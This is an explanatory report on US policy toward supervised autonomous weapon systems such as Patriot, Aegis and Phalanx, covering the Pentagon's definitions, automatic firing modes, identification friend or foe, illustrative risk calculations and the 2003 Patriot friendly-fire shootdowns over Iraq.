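# Unintended engagements by supervised autonomous weapon systems: a US policy problem since the early 2000s

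## What is a supervised autonomous weapon, and what counts as an unintended engagement?

A supervised autonomous weapon is one that can select and fire at targets by itself while a human operator watches and can stop it. The United States has relied on such weapons since the 1980s, mainly to defend ships and bases against aircraft and missiles. The best known are Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that protects a Navy ship at close range; Aegis, the combat system that links a warship's radar to its air-defence missiles; and Patriot, the Army's ground-based missile battery. Each has an automatic mode, in which the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless the operator intervenes. These modes exist because many missiles arriving at once could overwhelm the people defending a ship or base, as Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*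 (2014).

Sometimes such a weapon hits something that nobody meant to hit, as when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon calls this an unintended engagement. The Department of Defense (which has also used the title Department of War since September 2025) issued its main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The official terms for the classes of weapon and for what can go wrong with them come from this directive.

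### Three classes of weapon

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One example is the AIM-9, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile first used in combat in 1958. The pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile automatically steers toward it.

A supervised autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input, but its designers must give the operator a way to step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Patriot works this way in its automatic mode.

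Other autonomous weapons operate without a supervisor who can intervene. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, gives the example of the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the Navy fielded in the early 1980s. Sailors fired it towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If the missile found nothing there, it began searching by radar the whole area the ship could have reached since launch. The Navy never used it in combat and has since retired it.

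The Directive has two main classes, semi-autonomous and autonomous, with supervised weapons a subset of the second, but it is common to list supervised weapons as a third class. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) does this and pairs the three classes with a popular shorthand: a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for the rest. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the Directive for 2023, would drop the shorthand. Horowitz notes that the Directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop" and thinks that talk of loops suggests a constant human watch that even ordinary guided weapons do not have.

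Whether a weapon counts as autonomous does not depend on how advanced its software is. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the relationship between human and machine as one of several dimensions of autonomy, separate from the machine's complexity. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the Navy fielded in 1979, had a sonar that ignored surface ships and picked out the sound of submarines. When it detected a hostile submarine, it released a torpedo, with no human involved after the Navy had laid and activated the mine. CAPTOR is crude by current standards, but Work still counts it as autonomous (the Directive itself does not cover mines). A missile with advanced image recognition would be semi-autonomous if a pilot had to choose its target first.

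Horowitz writes that a person normally controls the Phalanx gun directly, but the operator switches it to automatic when more threats come in than a person can track. The gun is the same in both modes, and only the operator's job changes. For approval purposes, the Department of Defense treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous.

In Work's account, a person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon finds its own target after a person activates it. But "target" can mean a group, so the distinction depends heavily on how large that group can be. The CBU-105, a bomb that American aircraft dropped in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle without a person choosing which one. The department nevertheless regards the weapon as semi-autonomous, because a person has already chosen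 the group of vehicles.

LOCAAS, by contrast, was a small flying munition from the years after the 1991 Gulf War that could search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. Tests went well, but according to Work, the department never fielded it, because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high. The Directive's glossary places these two weapons on opposite sides of the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Under its definitions, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank is not. An operator may therefore send a semi-autonomous weapon against a particular column of tanks on a road, but a weapon sent to find any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous.

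Some of the classification still depends on intention and procedure rather than hardware. Certain missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make the seeker likely to detect only the targets the crews selected. If a crew's information is out of date, the missile may lock on to something else, but it would still be classed as semi-autonomous. The definitions remain in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them rather than replacing them.

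### Unintended engagements

The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to be targets of US military operations. This includes collateral damage, meaning harm to people and objects near a target, when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

Unintended engagements fall into a few kinds, although the definition does not list possible victims. One is fratricide, or friendly fire. In military slang, an incident is "blue-on-blue" when US forces hit their own side and "blue-on-green" when they hit allies or partners. A weapon may also hit civilians, such as the passengers of an airliner, or a neutral party, such as a warship belonging to a country outside the conflict. Another kind is excessive collateral damage, which can occur even when the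 weapon hits its intended target. For example, an interceptor might destroy an incoming missile over a town and scatter wreckage on the houses. Whether that counts as an unintended engagement depends on whether the harm exceeded what the commander had accepted and could lawfully accept.

An engagement can count as unintended whatever its cause. The Directive's glossary has a separate entry for "failure", which lists many possible causes, including coding errors, jamming, decoys, lost communications, confusing controls, human error and unforeseen situations. A weapon can therefore fail even when its software runs perfectly. The same entry sets the safety standard, which is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It gives no number for those levels, but says that they do not require seeking the lowest possible risk by never firing.

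The definition is harder to apply when people deliberately attack a target they have misidentified. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew meant to destroy the aircraft they had selected, but they thought it was a hostile military plane. The engagement was intended on a narrow reading of the definition, because they hit the aircraft they had chosen, but unintended on a broader reading, because nobody on the ship meant to target an airliner.

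Work takes the broader view. He calls target misidentification the biggest cause of unintended engagements, and cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which it accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. People made most of those misidentifications. The Directive probably supports him, since it lists human error among the causes of failure. But the broad reading makes automatic modes harder to judge, because it counts an infantryman's mistake together with a missile battery's, and little can be learned from the total about what the automation contributed. For that purpose, it helps to separate cases where people formed the wrong belief themselves from cases where a machine selected the target or supplied the wrong label.

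Human error and machine fault are often hard to separate in supervised weapons. Suppose a battery's software labels a friendly jet as an incoming missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends firing, and an operator with a few seconds to decide approves. The operator has chosen to shoot at that object, but only because of what the screen showed. In automatic mode, the system fires at the same jet unless the operator stops it. The operator intended to shoot down missiles in general and never chose the jet as a target. An investigator could classify the semi-automatic case as human error and the automatic case as a machine fault, although the same wrong label led to both.

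### From detection to firing

Military writers call the steps that lead to a shot the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or the kill chain. In air defence it runs roughly as follows.

1. *Detect.* The radar picks up a reflection from something in the air.
2. *Track.* The computer joins successive reflections into a path, with a position, height, speed and heading.
3. *Classify.* The system works out what kind of thing is following that path, such as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile.
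4. *Identify.* The system or the crew establishes whose it is: friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown.
5. *Decide.* A person, or in automatic mode the system, settles whether to fire.
6. *Engage.* The weapon fires and guides its shot to the target.
7. *Assess.* The crew or the system checks whether the shot worked and whether to fire again.

An error early in this chain affects the later steps. If the computer classifies an aircraft as a missile, whose aircraft it is may never be properly established, because friendly forces do not normally fire missiles at their own batteries. The supervisor's screen shows the results of several earlier judgements as a symbol and a label.

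The identification step relies heavily on a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator at the battery or on the ship sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a valid code. Despite its name, IFF can positively identify friends but not enemies, as Asia Times notes. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. If there is no valid reply, the aircraft could be an enemy, but it could just as well be a civilian aircraft without military equipment, or a friendly one whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. The interrogator may also be at fault.

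For decades US forces used a version called Mode 4, whose code changed once a day. Its replacement, Mode 5, changes the code every few seconds, and the Pentagon set June 2020 as the deadline for the conversion. Mode 5 also staggers replies from aircraft flying close together so that they do not overlap. It has a query called Lethal Interrogation, which a shooter sends just before firing and which can draw a reply even from a transponder in standby.

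New equipment had its own faults, as the services found when they tested Mode 5 together off the US East Coast in June 2013. According to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), Aegis could not come online when its part in the exercise began, because the published instructions for starting up its interrogator were wrong. Neither Patriot nor Aegis could make full use of Lethal Interrogation. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications to others over the military data link, because the services had installed different versions of the message standard. The crew of a ship or aircraft might thus know that a plane was friendly but have no direct way to tell the others. The services were planning fixes, and the test office wanted Patriot and Aegis to take part in another round of testing. These results are more than a decade old, but they show that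 IFF failures can have ordinary causes.

The decision to fire also depends on the rules of engagement, which are orders from higher command that set out when, where, against whom and with what degree of certainty forces may use their weapons. Commanders can make these rules stricter than the law of war requires. For example, they might forbid a crew to fire at an unidentified aircraft unless it behaves in a hostile way, but relax that rule for ballistic missiles, which leave almost no time to wait. A person who decides on each shot applies the rules to that case, but in automatic mode somebody has to apply them beforehand, by choosing the mode and the software's criteria, without knowing what will appear on the radar.

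### What kind of rule a directive is

Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), Pentagon directives set policy for the department's own components, and any instructions to the public or to other agencies must go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that Directive 3000.09 therefore does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

The Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs a directive and can replace it. The department's internal process for a substantive change has a standard timetable of 98 working days, but the Secretary can bypass it by making policy through a memorandum. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary may waive the Directive's requirement that senior officials approve certain weapons. Congress does not vote on any of this, though the Congressional Research Service lists recent laws that require the department to notify Congress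 of waivers and changes to the Directive.

A statute is harder to change because only Congress can amend or repeal it. A statute can bind every federal agency, and officials may waive it only where Congress has given them the power to do so. A treaty binds the states that join it, and the United States can ratify one only if two thirds of the senators voting agree. No single government can rewrite a treaty for the others, although a state may be able to withdraw. The most important treaty for these weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states negotiate limits or bans on particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a new rule.

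## What does an automatic mode do, and what is left for the human supervisor?

Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx can all work either semi-automatically, waiting for a person to approve each shot, or automatically, firing unless a person stops them. They differ in how much the crew can adjust beforehand and in what it can still stop once an engagement has begun. The public record is patchy. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, compiled open sources on 28 air-defence systems and found some of the information on automation vague or even contradictory. The main settings appear to be these:

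| System | Mode | What the system does | What a person must still do before it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Semi-automatic | Ranks threats and recommends engagements | Approve each engagement |
| Patriot | Automatic | Fires at whatever meets its criteria | Nothing |
| Aegis | Manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Choose the target, prepare the shot and order it |
| Aegis | Semi-Auto | Works out part of the aiming and launch data | Finish the preparation and order the shot |
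| Aegis | Auto SM | Picks out threats and does most of the preparation | Order the shot |
| Aegis | Auto-Special | Fires at whatever meets the crew's preset rules | Nothing, if the firing key is on |
| Phalanx | Manual | Tracks the target and points the gun | Order the gun to fire |
| Phalanx | Automatic | Searches, tracks, fires and checks the result | Nothing |

### Patriot

A Patriot crew chooses the identification mode and the engagement mode separately, according to a 2024 study of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the manual identification mode, an operator looks at a track's position, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions, and labels it friendly, hostile or unknown. In the automatic mode, the software assigns the label from the same evidence. A crew can therefore keep the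 decision to fire while the software labels tracks as hostile.

With both settings on automatic, the software determines what the object is, whose it is, how urgent it is and when to launch. Before then, commanders have chosen the mode and the rules of engagement, and engineers have written the firing criteria. In 2003 Patriot crews had only a handful of modes, and the criteria behind them were years old.

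Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had by then worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years, regards this as the system's main weakness. In *Patriot Wars*, he calls the automatic feature "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", or places where an operator can influence an engagement under way. But he also mentions batteries that were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, so crews could apparently limit the mode to one class of target, though they could do little to steer it within that class.

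The operator is left mostly with the power to stop an engagement, either before launch or by aborting the missile in flight. Crews can also put their launchers on standby, which prevents firing while the battery stays in automatic mode. But if the software is already tracking something it has classified as a threat, returning a launcher to "ready" is in effect an order to fire, and this contributed to the second shootdown of 2003.

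### Aegis

Aegis gives the crew far more to decide in advance. The Navy uses the word "doctrine" for the rules that a crew loads into the ship's computer, each of which sets out how to treat a certain kind of track. A captain might choose Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which leave little warning, and Auto SM for aircraft. (SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main air-defence weapon.)

Other doctrine works earlier in the chain from detection to firing. CSET lists one kind that sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area, another that assigns identities, and a third that removes tracks from the display if they look like clutter, such as weather. The third kind shows how much a supervisor depends on decisions made beforehand. If the crew wrote the rule badly, it could remove a real aircraft from the display, and the supervisor could not question a label or object to an engagement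 that the display did not show.

A ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors start drafting doctrine months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves it. They usually prepare one set of rules for ordinary conditions and another for saturation, when more threats arrive than the crew can handle. One button activates the whole saturation set, and only the captain or an officer with the captain's written authority may press it.

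After reaching its patrol area, the crew tests the rules against the real traffic there to see whether anything harmless would trigger them. The test is safe because a key, called the fire inhibit switch, controls power to the ship's launch circuits. With the key off, nothing can fire, even in Auto-Special. If a missile has already left the ship, the crew can still order it to destroy itself.

The modes differ greatly in speed. In a simulated engagement at the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia, a crew working manually identified a threat and launched a missile in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the firing time by more than half, and Auto-Special took a few seconds.

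### Phalanx

Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles, and its automatic mode handles the whole engagement, from detection to ceasing fire. In the sequence that Watts and Bode reproduce, the search radar picks up an incoming object at 10 miles, and the software starts tracking it and gives it a priority. A second radar locks on at 5 miles. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles and continues until it has stopped the threat, then turns to the next one or ceases fire.

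This published sequence includes a step where the software confirms that the object is a threat, but no separate step to establish whose it is. The crew has to address this mainly before switching the gun to automatic, by making sure that no friendly aircraft is likely to fly towards the ship in a way that resembles an attack. An operator can override the gun in automatic, but cannot recall shells already fired. A later version, introduced in 1999, added control stations where operators can visually identify helicopters and small boats, which are slow enough to leave time for this before firing.

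Phalanx has had accidents in both automatic and manual modes. During the 1991 Gulf War, the gun on the frigate USS Jarrett malfunctioned in automatic mode during an attempt to defend the battleship USS Missouri against Iraqi anti-ship missiles. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. The gun had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target, but it was under manual control, and a review board found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early. Two incidents are too few to show which mode is safer, but the Yugiri case shows that requiring a human order to fire does not always prevent the gun from firing on the wrong target.

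### Why engineers built automatic modes

Navies began to want such weapons after 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles. Until then, designers of naval air defences had focused mainly on aircraft. A missile flying fast and low gave a crew much less warning, so the United States began developing Phalanx in the 1970s. Aegis, which entered service in 1983, had to handle the many missiles that the Navy expected Soviet forces to fire at a fleet at once.

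An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic for its automatic mode from Safeguard, the first American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once it had permission to start, its computer largely controlled the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, because in a nuclear war people would accept almost any risk of error, and little else would be flying at that height.

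Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, airliners and clutter, where misclassification is much more likely. Studies of the system that Hawley took part in from the late 1970s supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. Patriot had the mode because the logic already existed and crews might need it in a major war with the Soviet Union.

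### From emergency setting to default

Within two decades the Army's guidance was the opposite. The change began when the Army upgraded Patriot, from 1988, to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. These engagements were too fast and complex for a person to control step by step. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Iraqi Scud missiles.

The number of Scuds that Patriot stopped is still disputed, but the Army was very pleased with the system after the war. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, which he attributes to the software's errors in classifying and identifying tracks. Because none ended in a shootdown, he says, people became complacent. In 1992 he warned those responsible for the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but he says he "got nowhere".

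The habit became written policy in 2002, when, according to CSET, an Army manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The manual noted that crews had very limited time to decide about ballistic missiles. CSET also cites a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, that found the Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster.

Hawley lost this argument and wrote about it long afterwards, so his account of the Army's mood deserves some caution, but the 2002 manual confirms the outcome he describes. Each step towards that outcome had a plausible reason. Ballistic missiles required more automation, and a war without a mistaken shootdown seemed to show that the mode was safe. But the error was rare, so that war was a weak test for it, and the need to react quickly to ballistic missiles was never a reason to trust the software to identify them correctly.

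Crews will use automatic mode more when it is the default, because they then need a reason to switch it off rather than a reason to switch it on. Making it the default does not make every shot automatic, and one of the two shootdowns of 2003 happened in semi-automatic mode.

### Illustration: the time to object

The value of a supervisor's veto depends first of all on time. A simple estimate is:

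*time to object = (distance ÷ closing speed) − time the system needs to track and fire*

"Distance" here means how far the target travels between detection and the point where the weapon must fire. The figures below illustrate the calculation and don't come from a real engagement. They use the Phalanx distances above, with detection at 10 miles and the first shots at 2 miles, so the missile covers 8 miles. Watts and Bode found no published reaction time for Phalanx but give 5 to 6 seconds for Goalkeeper, a similar Dutch gun, so the calculation assumes 6 seconds.

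A missile flying at 600 miles per hour, somewhat below the speed of sound, covers 8 miles in 48 seconds. Subtracting 6 seconds leaves the supervisor 42 seconds. At 1,500 miles per hour, about twice the speed of sound, the missile covers the same distance in 19 seconds, which leaves the supervisor 13.

Late detection shortens the time further. If the radar first picks up the missile at 5 miles, only 3 miles remain before the gun must fire. The supervisor then has 12 seconds against the slower missile and about 1 second against the faster one, which is too little time to use the veto in practice.

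Several missiles arriving at once also reduce the time for each decision. If six of the slower missiles appear together at 10 miles, a supervisor who considers them one by one has 42 seconds for all six, or 7 seconds each. In that time the supervisor must notice the track, work out what it is, decide and press a button.

The formula gives the same time in both modes, because the mode does not affect the missile's speed. If the crew does not act within that time, a weapon in automatic mode fires and may destroy a friendly aircraft, while a weapon in semi-automatic mode does not fire and may let an enemy missile through. When the crew selects a mode, it is therefore choosing in advance which of these errors to risk.

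### Illustration: the harm done before correction

The first calculation concerns a single shot. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, is more concerned with what happens after the first mistake. Risk, in this account, has two parts, the probability of a failure and its consequences, and debates about whether machines or people make more errors deal only with the first. The second part depends heavily on how long a failing weapon goes on firing before someone corrects it. In its simplest form:

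*harm before correction = wrong engagements per minute × minutes needed to notice and stop*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a battery's software begins to label friendly jets as enemy missiles and that two jets a minute come within range. In automatic mode, the battery fires at each one. If the crew needs three minutes to hear of the losses, understand the cause and shut the system down, the battery will have fired at six friendly jets.

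In semi-automatic mode, a careful operator might spend a minute on each recommendation, be fooled by the first and approve the shot, then hear that an aircraft is missing and approve no more. The result would be one wrong engagement a minute for one minute, or one in total.

An official who compares only failure rates can choose the more harmful arrangement. Suppose the fault appears once in 1,000 days of operation in the automatic battery and once in 500 days in the semi-automatic one. The automatic battery fails half as often, but over 1,000 days it will produce six wrong engagements, compared with two for the semi-automatic battery.

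Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the amount of damage a weapon can do before correction. He includes several factors that the simple product leaves out. A weapon with more ammunition can keep firing longer, and one with a longer range can find more wrong targets. The damage also depends on the weapon's payload and the type of target. Identical weapons share software, so a flaw in one battery probably exists in all of them. If ten batteries met the same conditions, the six wrong engagements would become sixty. Ten human operators are unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same moment.

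A very low error rate may not be enough either. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide per encounter. In a large air campaign, batteries and friendly aircraft may come within range of each other millions of times, and one million encounters at that rate would produce 100 fratricides.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A person who must approve each shot loosens the coupling. Scharre compares that person to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. The halt comes too late to prevent the first loss but stops others from following.

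In this scheme, supervised weapons carry more risk than weapons that wait for approval, because they may fire several wrong shots before anyone reacts. They carry less risk than weapons with no supervisor, partly because the crew of a ship or battery sits close to the weapon, has a wired connection to it and can physically disable it. A distant supervisor would rely on software and a communications link, both of which an enemy might attack, and the designers would have to decide whether the weapon should stop or carry on if the link failed.

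The argument is persuasive, but it assumes a careful operator, which is why semi-automatic mode did better in the example. An operator who approved every recommendation at once would also fire at six jets in three minutes, at two a minute. Scharre accepts this, and says that unwarranted trust in automation would leave a human in the loop "in name only". The direct evidence is also thin, consisting largely of the Patriot crews of 2003, who regained control after each shootdown, and comparisons with nuclear power stations, airliners and stock markets.

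### When waiting costs lives

The second formula also omits the deaths that can result when a weapon holds its fire and lets a missile through. In 1987 two missiles from an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors.

The first illustration shows how semi-automatic mode can fail against several missiles at once. If six of the slower missiles arrive together and an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only four shots in 42 seconds. The other two missiles will reach the ship unless another defence stops them. Automatic mode removes the approval delay, although the gun might still miss.

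Scharre and Hawley both accept the use of automatic modes. Scharre calls the value of supervised defensive weapons "clear" and notes that more than 30 countries have systems with such modes. Despite his criticism of Patriot, Hawley warns that supervisors can trust a system too little as well as too much, and that a supervisor who interferes constantly during a saturation attack may defeat the purpose of the automatic mode.

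They object to its routine use, and some weapons suggest that a crew can often respond quickly without it. The Army's C-RAM, a land-based relative of Phalanx, protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. It finds, tracks and aims at each round automatically, and it marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as a no-fire zone. A person still confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that the zone is clear, then presses a button. The software tracks many aircraft at once better than a person can, and the person is there to handle situations the programmers did not foresee. Scharre considers this arrangement close to ideal.

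Human approval works only if the person has enough time to check the system's assessment. In March 2018 Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, fired several missiles in response to machine-gun fire from Gaza. The commander of Israel's air defences, Zvika Haimovich, blamed an over-sensitive system rather than human or technical error, and said that his forces had "five seconds to decide". An approval given in five seconds may differ very little from automatic mode. This incident wasted some interceptors, but a similar launch over a battlefield could also endanger friendly aircraft.

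Which of the two risks is greater therefore depends on the situation. A ship alone at sea facing a dozen incoming missiles has much to gain from automatic fire and has few friendly aircraft nearby. A battery that encounters an occasional missile and hundreds of friendly jets a day has less to gain and many more chances to hit a friendly aircraft. Aegis crews can allow for this by keeping separate rules for saturation attacks and setting different modes for different threats. But setting modes by threat type works only if the software identifies the type correctly. If it mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, it applies the rules for missiles, which leave the supervisor the least time to object.

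## What happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq: a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Three airmen died. Between those losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery and damaged its radar.

Official explanations took up to two years to appear. An Army briefing on early lessons gave no explicit causes, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In September 2003 an Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), suggested only that problems with training and with connecting different systems might have contributed. The British and American findings on the Tornado came out in May 2004, and the findings on the F/A-18 in December. The Defense Science Board (2005) reported last, with a short summary of a classified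 study of all three incidents.

### The Tornado

The Tornado, numbered ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 2.48 a.m. Kuwait time on 23 March, when it was still 22 March in Britain, which is one reason published dates differ. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names the dead as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

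Most of the public detail comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which presents the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The board worked in parallel with US Army investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

The American battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States that night, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider air picture that other units shared. The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but its rules of engagement also let it fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

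According to *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), the Patriot radar detected the Tornado after it re-entered Kuwaiti airspace. When the pilot began to descend towards the base, the aircraft's flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the battery crew's screen showed the symbol for one coming directly at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It fired, and the missile struck the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, instantly killing both men aboard.

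The Tornado's transponder had probably failed without anyone noticing. Ground crew had tested it before the engines started and found it working, and a British air-defence unit that routinely checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the Ministry of Defence summary reports no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The board thought a power failure the most likely cause, and found that some power failures might not set off a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying with a broken transponder, but the airmen could not use them without knowing theirs was broken.

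For IFF, coalition aircraft used the encrypted Mode 4 and a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, perhaps because the crew had such poor contact with headquarters. The board listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them might have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the aircraft's entire transponder.

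The board also criticised the software's criteria for recognising missiles, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The crew's training likewise covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. The Army taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

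The summary does not state which mode the battery was in. It describes the battery as operating "autonomously", but this means that the crew was cut off from headquarters, not that the battery fired automatically. It also describes the crew weighing the evidence and then launching, which fits semi-automatic mode. If the battery was in that mode, a person approved the shot based on a wrong label.

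The British and American authorities published their conclusions on the same day but stressed different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined. In a statement to Parliament, the junior defence minister Caplin (2004) said there was no single cause. He named the failed transponder, the broad criteria in the software, and rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

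Both sides agreed that the crew had obeyed its rules. The British explanation is more useful, because some transponders will fail in any large air campaign, and a battery that depends on all of them working will eventually fire on a friendly aircraft. McCarthy's thesis supports this view, using a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson that looks for dangerous interactions between the parts of a system as well as for broken parts. The radar tracked a real object, the software applied its criteria, and the missile hit its target, so apart from the transponder, most of the equipment worked as its designers intended.

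The inquiry's reviewers proposed two inexpensive changes on the British side: a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and an IFF check with a control station after each take-off. The board also wanted air route planners to work more closely with the people who ran operations. ZG710 had kept to the published speed and height for its return, but the people who wrote that procedure had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles pointed.

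### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Two nights earlier, another Patriot crew had shot down what it thought was a missile of the same kind.

The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. It counts the episode among Patriot's three fratricide incidents, although the battery was the victim and the pilot fired the only shot. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising the weapon when it locked on. But StrategyPage gives no source, and the official accounts do not mention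 it.

By then, many allied pilots thought Patriot was more dangerous to them than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile, according to the historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. A pilot who expects friendly batteries to shoot at him has a reason to fire first when one locks on. It is unclear whether that expectation influenced this pilot, who would also have fired at a radar he believed was Iraqi.

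### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot launch. Hawley describes how they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that even in automatic mode nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This safeguard worked only if the person ordering a launcher back to ready remembered which mode the batteries were in.

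On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying south to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after bombing targets in Baghdad. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reports that an E-3 radar aircraft was tracking both jets and had reported them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them but listed them as unknown. Nobody matched its tracks to those of the E-3, so the correct identification was not used.

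The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's summary of what happened next. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre that coordinated the batteries, and the centre designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the target was the battery itself and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the missile was real.

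The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system launched within seconds. It used the PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that destroys its target by colliding with it. A PAC-3 turns on its own seeker close to the expected point of impact. This one was searching for a ballistic missile when it detected the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30.

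White died near Karbala. Reports conflicted over whether Iraqi or friendly fire had hit him, until Central Command said it believed a Patriot was responsible, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*.

### Did a person or the machine fire?

Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown differ on what the radar had detected and who decided to fire. Lawrence Lewis, who wrote the CNA paper, gave a different version himself five months later. In *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), he says that the system recommended the target and the operator approved the engagement.

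| Account | What the radar had picked up | What led to the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command, in The Washington Post | White's jet, mistaken for a missile | The command centre ordered two missiles |
| Hawley | A false track caused by radar interference | An order to ready the launchers, after which automatic mode fired |
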